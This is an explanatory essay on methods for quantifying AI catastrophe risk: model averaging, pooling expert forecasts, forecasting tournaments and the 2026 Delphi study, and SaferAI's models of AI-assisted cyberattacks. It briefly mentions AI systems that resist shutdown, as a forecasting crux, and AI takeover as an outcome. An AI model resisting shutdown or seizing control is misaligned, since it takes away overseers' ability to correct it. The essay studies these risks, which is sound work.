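Running the models side by side leaves the decision-maker with several answers. Some methods for choosing policies can work with that, but an analyst who wants a single probability has to weight the models. Suppose one model gives a 5% risk and has a weight of 0.7, and another gives 60% and has a weight of 0.3:

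0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

Moving 0.1 of weight from the low model to the high one raises the result by 5.5 percentage points, to 27%. If the low model is Carlsmith's, and the analyst raises the probability of its first premise, that advanced AI is feasible, from 0.65 to 0.85, that model's result goes from 5.1% to 6.7%. The weighted result rises by only about 1.1 points. The modest change in the weights therefore moves the result about five times as much as the large change in the premise.

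This makes it important to have good grounds for the weights. *Bayesian model averaging* takes them from data. For a catastrophe C, models M₁, M₂ and so on, and data D:

P(C | D) = the sum over all models of P(C | Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ | D)

P(Mₖ | D) = P(D | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / the sum over all models of P(D | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)

Each model starts with a weight P(Mₖ), and gains weight if it gave the observed data a higher probability than its rivals did. Suppose the two models above also disagree about whether an AI system will do serious damage on its own initiative within two years. The low model gives this a 10% chance and the high model 50%. If it happens, the low model's new weight is 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32, and the combined risk rises from 21.5% to 42.5%. If it doesn't happen, the low model's weight rises to 0.81 and the combined risk falls to 15.6%. (This assumes that the event doesn't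 change either model's own estimate.)

Weather forecasters can do this well because they find out every day which models were right. Jackson and colleagues note that the resulting probabilities are well calibrated, so rain follows about 70% of the forecasts that give it a 70% chance. AI catastrophes have no such record, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting would barely change the weights. If each model spreads its risk evenly over 40 years, a year without a catastrophe raises the low model's weight from 0.700 to 0.703.

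Smaller events help only if the modellers assign them probabilities in advance, as in the two-year example. Most haven't done so, and Carlsmith's six numbers, for instance, don't include a forecast for next year's incidents. Until such forecasts exist, the weights in an average of AI risk models are mostly opinions about structure, expressed as numbers. The formula also assumes that one of the models on the list is right. If all of them are wrong, more data will shift the weight towards the one that fits best, which may still be a bad model.

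### Detailed arguments and track records

The Analytica model lets its users set the weights themselves. It combines Carlsmith's argument, an *inside view* that works through causes step by step, with several *outside views*, which ask how similar cases turned out. The modellers chose five reference classes:

- new species that are more intelligent than existing ones
- earlier predictions of human extinction
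- claims that the present century is the most important in history
- long-range predictions about society
- predictions that a technology will transform the world

Users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the outside views point to a catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give the detailed argument relative to these views. If the detailed argument gets three times the weight, a detailed estimate of 9% and an outside estimate of 1% average to 7%. With equal weights, they average to 5%. The researchers who discussed the model recommended equal weights, which put more trust in the outside views than the default setting did. They pointed out that financial markets had not reacted as if transformative AI were near, and that few outsiders had scrutinized the arguments about the difficulty of alignment.

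Past predictions of disaster may have failed because people acted on the warnings, and the same could happen with AI. A warning usually describes what will happen if nobody acts, so people who read it as a forecast overlook the response to it. The modellers call this *sleepwalk bias*. It is a good reason to check whether a detailed model includes the human response, but it's less clear that it justifies a separate estimate. Carlsmith already allowed for people correcting their mistakes after early accidents, so averaging his result with a number lowered to account for sleepwalk bias could count that response twice.

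Different reference classes also support different conclusions. Humans have displaced many less intelligent species, which suggests that AI is dangerous, but most predictions of human extinction have been wrong, which is a reason to doubt the warnings. Choosing between these comparisons takes the same kind of judgement as choosing between a chain and a checklist. The weights at least make that judgement visible, and a reader who finds the species comparison more relevant can change them.

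### The chance that every model is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) dealt with a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable*. They were interested in very small risk estimates, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. If A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, then:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate is usually just P(C | A). When it is tiny, the second half of the formula can be much larger. David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's questions implied a risk of 0.00002%. Suppose he were 99% sure that the argument and his numbers were sound, and thought the risk would be 1% if they weren't. The second half would then be 0.01 × 1% = 0.01%, which is 500 times his estimate.

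The correction is less dramatic for larger estimates. If an analyst gives a 10% chance that both models in the weighted example are badly wrong, and a risk of 5% to 50% in that case, the combined figure moves from 21.5% to between 20% and 24%.

Such a reserve differs from the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for catastrophes outside his premises, which can only raise the estimate. A model can also be wrong because it leaves out something that protects people, so the reserve can lower the estimate too. A value for P(C | not A) is hard to choose because by definition no sound model can supply it. But leaving the reserve out amounts to assuming that the models can't be wrong.

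### When models agree on what to do

Jackson and colleagues argue that two models may give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank measures A, B and C in the same order. For a government deciding what to do first, that shared ranking may be more useful than an accurate total.

This works when the decision is about which measures to put first. It doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. A measure that removes a fifth of the risk lowers it by 1 percentage point in a model where the risk is 5%, and by 12 points in a model where it is 60%. Models can also agree on a ranking because they share a mistake. If every model leaves out theft of the AI system, none of them will rank security highly.

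Disagreement about structure can also reverse the ranking. Suppose three independent safeguards (testing, monitoring and an emergency shutdown) each have a 50% chance of failing. In one model, a catastrophe happens only if all three fail, as in a chain, while in the other it happens if any one fails, as in Soares's checklist. A government can pay to improve either testing a lot or all three safeguards slightly.

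| Measure | Risk if all three must fail | Risk if any one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Testing fails 10% of the time | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Each safeguard fails 35% of the time | 4.3% | 72.5% |

If all three safeguards have to fail, one very good safeguard protects against almost everything, so the government should spend the money on testing. If any failure is enough, excellent testing still leaves two weak safeguards, so it's better to improve all three. Both models use the same probabilities for the safeguards, so better estimates of those probabilities wouldn't settle the disagreement.

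With a weight of 0.7 on the all-must-fail model and 0.3 on the other model, the two measures come out almost equal, at 25.0% for better testing and 24.8% for improving everything. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, better testing becomes the better option, at 17.5% compared with 17.9% for improving everything.

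## How can disagreement between experts be measured and shown?

The last few examples used weights from one imaginary analyst. A government would normally ask several experts, through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements. Their answers on AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even after they have spent weeks going through each other's arguments.

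### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, answered dozens of shorter-term questions, and tried to persuade each other. The institute offered money for persuasion as well as for accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, across all causes, the median expert saw a 20% chance of catastrophe (the death of about a tenth of humanity) and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the experts' median for extinction was about 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

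Few participants changed their minds. Those who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, a pattern that differences in knowledge of AI can't easily explain. Some of the disagreement is probably about how dangerous the world is in general.

### Searching for the questions that divide people

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI, and had them read, debate and hold video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

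In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small convergence was due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

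The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems that can operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

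An invented pair shows why even a good question closes so little of the gap:

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The gap between the two people is now 24.9 points. It would widen to 29.7 if the evaluators made the finding and shrink to about 17.5 if they didn't. If we give the finding a 40% chance, midway between the two people's estimates, the expected gap is 22.4 points, a tenth smaller than now. It shrinks only because the two disagree about how likely the finding is, and would stay at 24.9 if both gave it the same chance. A question about the next few years can therefore settle only disagreements that show up in that time.

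The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, which included very low human well-being and large falls in population. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the original gap therefore comes from differences over timing and which outcomes count. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years.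 The takeover that Christiano described, in which everyone might live, would not necessarily qualify.

### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

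This is weak evidence for the more worried group. The four measures track progress in similar AI systems, so they are closer to one test than to four. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so governments can't yet use the participants' record to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

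Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The panellists have twice predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters still predicted less impact, but their median date for AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years before the experts'.

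An older gap between experts and superforecasters remained in a survey on AI research itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports median probabilities of 20% from experts and 8% from superforecasters for a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. The ten-level scale measures AI's importance, whether its effects are good or bad, so people can agree that AI will matter a great deal and still disagree about catastrophe.

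### The 2026 Delphi study

A *Delphi study* asks experts the same questions in several anonymous rounds and shows them the group's answers and reasons between rounds, so they can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risk areas, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each area they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

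Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

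A second set of answers assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Five areas stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- concentration of power (11%)

The figure for every area stayed at 5% or more. The figure for competition between developers fell the most, from about 17% to 7%. But the survey didn't specify what the efforts were, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few company policies.

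These numbers are much higher than those from earlier forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments only counted events that killed hundreds of millions of people as catastrophes, while in the Delphi study a very expensive year of cybercrime could also count. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), lists a million deaths first among the outcomes with "at least a 10 per cent chance". The experts gave no separate probability for deaths, and some may have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

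The results also don't include the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. The areas overlap. For example, an AI that helps to make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If all the answers refer to the same few disasters, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. If 18 areas were independent and had a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

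### Who answers, and how the question is put

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers and to answer surveys about them. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The concerned experts in the 2023 project were recruited through the same movement and through Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

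The Delphi team invited 826 people directly, of whom 20% completed the survey, and let others nominate themselves. Experts rated only their own specialisms, where they may be especially worried. The field is also small, and the risk modellers Krystal Jackson and Malcolm Murray are among the paper's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel. The survey's numbers may therefore not be an independent check on Jackson and Murray's models.

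Superforecasters aren't a neutral standard either. They earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a couple of years, mostly about geopolitics, where it often works well to assume that little will change.

Wording can matter more than selection. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because they were used to probabilities or had already formed a view. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would reduce the experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI to 0.3%.

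Researchers can also misreport what they asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its monthly panel, presented panellists' answers as their own probabilities for each speed of AI progress. The institute had asked them to predict how the panel would later judge that speed. It revised the report after critics including titotal pointed out the error.

### Two ways to pool two opinions

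*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The medians at the start of the 2023 project, 0.1% and 25%, make a good test case. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

With equal weights this gives 12.6%. *Logarithmic pooling* takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds instead, the kind of average that gave Froolow 1.6%:

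o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂

Probabilities of 0.1% and 25% correspond to odds of about 0.001 and 0.333. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.0183, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about 12.5%, so the choice of averaging rule changes the answer by a factor of about seven.

Linear pooling suits someone who thinks that one of the two people has the right probability but can't tell which. The calculation is the same as for the baskets of red balls, with one basket for each person. The result can't fall below 12.5%, half of the concerned person's 25%, however low the sceptic's probability is.

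Logarithmic pooling treats the two answers as noisy readings of the same quantity on the log-odds scale, where 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 9%. If the sceptic's answer dropped from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the linear result would hardly change, but the logarithmic result would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

Neither rule works when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two evaluators start at 50%, and each runs an independent test that raises their estimate to 80%. Somebody who knows both results should estimate 94%, but both rules give 80%.

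Pooled opinions also have to be updated when new evidence arrives. A pooling rule is *externally Bayesian* if pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose the sceptic and the concerned person see a warning sign that they both consider ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which raises the sceptic's probability to 1% and the concerned person's to 77%.

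| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39.0% | 58.9% |
| Logarithmic | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Logarithmic pooling passes the test, and linear pooling with fixed weights fails it. This seems a strong argument for the logarithmic rule if the weights should stay fixed, but it is not clear that they should. The concerned person had given the warning sign about three times the probability that the sceptic had, so under the Bayesian model averaging described earlier, that person's weight would rise from 50% to 76%. Both linear calculations would then give 58.9%.

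Logarithmic pooling can give a total risk below every expert's estimate when experts disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose one expert gives AI takeover a 20% probability and human misuse of AI 1%, another gives the reverse, and the two outcomes are mutually exclusive. Both experts put the total risk at 21%, and linear pooling also gives 21%. Logarithmic pooling gives 21% if the analyst pools only the totals, but about 10% if the analyst pools the three outcomes (takeover, misuse and neither) and then adds the results for takeover and misuse.

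The tournament used medians, and its pooled forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individuals. This is a good reason to pool forecasts of hydrogen prices, but it doesn't show which pooling rule is best for a rare event on which two camps disagree a hundredfold. The median can be very unstable in such cases. If 11 people give forecasts near 0.1% and 12 give forecasts near 25%, the median is close to 25%, but it drops to about 0.1% if two people leave the larger camp.

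### Four ways to show the same panel

Imagine a panel of 22 people in which 11 say 0.1% and 11 say 25%. An analyst could show their views in any of these ways:

| Display | What a reader would see |
|---|---|
| One pooled number | 12.6% or 1.8%, depending on the rule |
| A fitted spread | A logit-normal curve with its median at 1.8% |
| Each expert's own line | 11 lines ending at 0.1% and 11 at 25% |
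| Results by worldview | A sceptical result and a concerned one, with the reasons for each |

The pooled number is the easiest to use, but it is also the easiest to misread. The Delphi study's results are averages, so they are linear pools. The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities has a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows the uncertainty in the average, and it gets narrower as more people answer, however much they disagree, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that the experts agreed. If about 120 experts answered, which is how many claimed expertise in this area, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points between individuals, so many of their estimates must have been far from 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues also say in the text that experts differed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

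A fitted spread at least shows that experts disagree, and a modeller can use it in a Monte Carlo simulation. For the panel of 22, though, it would put about a third of its weight between 0.5% and 6%, where nobody's estimate lies. Readers would think that many of the experts held moderate views, when the panel is split into two groups.

To draw individual lines, the analyst runs the model once for each person, using all of that person's answers together. This keeps the links between answers that Froolow's random sampling broke, so readers can see whether somebody is pessimistic about every step or only about one. The Forecasting Research Institute's public repository, *adversarial-collab*, makes this possible for the 2023 project because it lists each participant's forecasts by alias and camp. The method would work less well for the Delphi study, where most lines would have gaps. A line also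 doesn't show how firmly a person holds a view, or how much of it rests on evidence rather than ignorance.

Grouping experts by worldview makes a large panel's views easier to read, provided the groups match how the experts actually divide. Grouping by profession may not do this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found more disagreement within groups than between them. For a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the economists' pooled distribution, which includes each person's own uncertainty, were about 45% and 65%.

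Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, to separate disagreement about the speed of AI from disagreement about its effects. For the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, differences between experts considering the same scenario made up about half of the variance, and differences between the scenarios only about 4%. Most of the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. A survey on catastrophe could use the same design by asking everyone to estimate the risk if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and if it doesn't. The analyst could then group people by the answer on which they differ most.

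The 2023 project shows how such groups can both help and mislead readers. A reader who thinks the world usually changes slowly can find the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and see what else they believe. But the institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so readers can't use the wide gap between the two groups of 11 to judge how many experts hold views in the middle.

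## What did the first quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks find?

The experts in the previous section estimated the chance of whole catastrophes. SaferAI asked its experts much narrower questions, such as how likely a criminal group is to complete one step of an attack if it has an AI that can solve a particular test problem. It then combined the answers into an estimate of yearly damage in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack. Most of them would do far less damage than the catastrophe Carlsmith studied, though sabotage of a large power grid could cost billions. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so analysts have more data on cyberattacks than on most other risks from advanced AI.

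### From a test score to yearly damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack could give 560 scenarios, so the team kept a few that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attempt succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the modellers multiply the probabilities of the steps.
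3. Estimate each factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI can do. The team used two public tests, Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given test problem and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder.
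6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Here is an invented example of the calculation, with one number for each factor instead of a range:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiple | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 34% |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 16% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 34% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 16% |
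| Yearly damage | $20 million | $64.8 million | 3.24 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the shares in the last column are calculated using logarithms. For the number of attackers, the share is ln 1.5 / ln 3.24, or 34%. This breakdown is one of the main reasons to build such a model. If most of the increase came from new attackers, the police might be able to do more about it than software companies.

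The baseline needs checking too, because attackers rarely publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, and small errors would have been harder to catch.

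### Nine people and five simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 security experts for the fifth step, and nine agreed. They worked on a single scenario, in which a professional criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had 50 values to estimate. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and estimated everything again. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

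The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some outliers were about as confident as everybody else. One expert, who gave a value three times lower than the baseline, had apparently overlooked the baseline.

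For the other eight scenarios, the team gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security specialists, such as a leader of simulated attacks on large companies, and collected a set of estimates for each. On the ransomware scenario, where both human and simulated estimates exist, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If two of the three quantities are 70% lower, the total is about eleven times lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). For the increase in total risk, the gap between human and simulated experts exceeded a factor of ten in some cases.

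Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but there are reasons to be wary of the simulated experts. Their estimates sometimes fell when the AI in the question became more capable, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier problems. The human experts saw all the problems side by side, which may have led them to give steadily rising answers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the human experts and, unlike them, didn't widen their ranges for AI systems that don't exist yet. All five simulated experts were Claude Sonnet 4.5 given different descriptions, so their opinions weren't independent. That model's own score on Cybench also defined the "current" level of AI in the study, so it was partly estimating how useful it would itself be to criminals.

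A human specialist checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. But eight of the nine models rely on simulated estimates, which gave much lower totals than human estimates in the only case where the two could be compared.

### What the nine models show

The team ran each model for three cases: no AI help, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI that solves everything in both tests (the "saturated" case). The table shows the change from no AI help to the best AI of late 2025.

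| Attacker | Target and type of attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small or medium-sized firms, invoice fraud | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Small criminal group | Data-rich organisations, theft and extortion | Higher |
| Small criminal group | Small firms, stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Professional criminal group | Banks and online businesses, overloading their services | Higher |
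| Professional criminal group | Small firms, ransomware | Higher |
| Professional criminal group | Large firms, ransomware | Lower |
| Leading cyber institution | Regional electricity company, sabotage | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Large electricity company, sabotage | Higher |
| Top-priority state operation | Government and defence, espionage | Lower |

The two decreases look odd, since attackers who find an AI useless can simply stop using it. The simulated experts wrote that current tools would get in skilled attackers' way and sometimes mislead them. But Murray and colleagues found a second cause in the ranges. For quantities they used a distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is

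(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimates for some quantity are 1 (low), 5 (best guess) and 45 (high), which give a mean of 11. If a simulated expert then estimates 3, 5 and 7 for the world with AI, the mean falls by more than half, to 5, although the best guess hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges like this where the baseline was wide and lopsided, so the decreases are probably partly an artefact of those ranges.

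In the saturated case, the estimated risk was significantly higher still. No single factor drove the increase in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one. The increase also showed no clear pattern by attacker skill, so the models don't support a general claim that AI helps amateurs more than professionals. The team included pairs of small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for electricity companies.

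The ransomware scenario with human estimates also shows which part of an attack fails most often. Without AI, gaining higher permissions on a computer was a bigger obstacle than moving from one computer to the next. With late-2025 AI, moving between computers was the bigger obstacle. A defender could use that result even if the dollar figures were badly wrong. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

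### Has the saturated case arrived?

When the team ran its simulations in October 2025, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench problems it attempted, succeeding in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic had left out the other five problems for technical reasons, but it concluded that the test was no longer informative enough about the best models. SaferAI counts a problem as solved if the AI succeeds in more than nine out of ten attempts, so the hypothetical case for Cybench was reached about six months after the simulations.

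The evidence for BountyBench is less direct. According to Stanford AI Lab, the test has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws. The 12.5% was a detection score, and exploitation scores had already reached 67.5% when the test came out. These skills have improved a great deal since. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in real software with little human guidance and turn many of them into working attacks. The model also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The best models of late 2026 are therefore probably at or near the saturated level on both tests, though this has not been demonstrated.

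Actual damage may still be below the saturated estimate, because SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could secure their own software first. The present risk depends on how soon attackers get similar abilities, either by defeating a commercial model's safeguards or by using a model that anyone can download. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets access, but they left this factor out because safeguards were still easy enough to defeat.

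Saturation also prevents the risk models from distinguishing between AI systems, because SaferAI's method gives the same risk estimate to any two systems with full marks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Developers have moved on to other tests. Anthropic, for example, compares its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 with earlier ones on tests including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. To use a new test, SaferAI has to question experts again, because their previous answers apply only to the problems they saw. The team is working on adding realistic simulated networks and records of incidents.

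### Would it be better to ask for the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this multiplication helps. He guesses that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing an AI model to security experts in detail and asking them how much damage it will do in a year. The experts could then use everything they know about the model instead of two test scores, and allow for things the four factors leave out, such as governments stepping in once losses become very large.

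SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about, and that consensus on them is easier to reach. Roger thought ease of consensus was a bad reason to use them. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the answers fit together. The modeller settles that disagreement for them by choosing a structure, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

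For example, suppose two experts agree that AI will double the chance of success in attacks that now cause $20 million in damage a year. SaferAI's formula would then give $40 million. But the first expert thinks companies would respond by improving their security, which would limit the damage to $25 million. The second thinks the profits would attract twice as many attackers, which would raise it to $80 million. A model that varies only the chance of success would give $40 million for both experts and show no disagreement between them. SaferAI also asks experts about the number of attackers, so its model would capture some of the second expert's view, but not the first's.

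SaferAI had two better replies. First, experts who answer a broad question may disagree partly because they are imagining quite different attacks, and Roger's approach can't separate this from real disagreement about the risk. Second, a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a defender with a limited budget needs to know. SaferAI was more tentative about whether breaking a question into parts makes estimates more accurate. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which it did, but acknowledged that these results may not carry over to its own models, and that multiplying the parts may cancel any accuracy gained by asking narrower questions. Murray and colleagues had already written that splitting a step into specific routes will miss some real ones, which an expert thinking about the whole step might have allowed for.

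*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) asked experts directly how much harm worms, which are malicious programs that spread themselves, would cause if AI with the relevant abilities were widely available. Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the respondents disagreed about which safeguards would help most. The study shows that experts can estimate these risks directly, but it does not show that their estimates are accurate.

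To decide between the two approaches, researchers could give a large group of security experts the same description of an AI model, then ask a randomly chosen half the narrow questions and the other half for the total. Everyone would forecast next year's losses from several kinds of attack. Researchers could then use insurers' records to see which forecasts came closer, as long as the insurers counted losses the same way throughout. A cheaper first step would be to ask the same people both questions, much as Open Philanthropy did with the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report. SaferAI would like to use both methods and correct the narrow one with the broad one, but hasn't had the time or money.

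Some of the checks that SaferAI proposes would test only the model's estimates for single steps, whereas Roger doubts how the model combines them. For example, Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI. One of the ransomware models implies that once AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. This prediction is more useful because security companies would notice such a large increase. If it doesn't happen within a year or so of attackers getting such an AI, something in the model is wrong.

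### Attackers and defenders who react

The models treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, though easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and the number of attackers is equally likely to be 100 or 300. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is 6 when the two are independent, but (100 × 1% + 300 × 5%) / 2 = 8 when the 5% chance always occurs with 300 attackers.

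The models also hold defences constant. If companies in the second case react to the wave of attacks by halving the 5%, the average drops from 8 to 4.25, below the independent estimate. So we can't say in general whether the models overstate or understate the risk. Murray and colleagues justify leaving defenders out by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster. That seems reasonable for a small water company, but less so for the large software firms that received Mythos Preview before the public.

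SaferAI avoided one problem with Froolow's simulation because each run uses a single expert's estimates. Statistical tools can also link the factors within one expert's estimates, but SaferAI decided against them. Experts would have had to estimate the strength of every link too, and poor estimates might do more harm than assuming there are no links.

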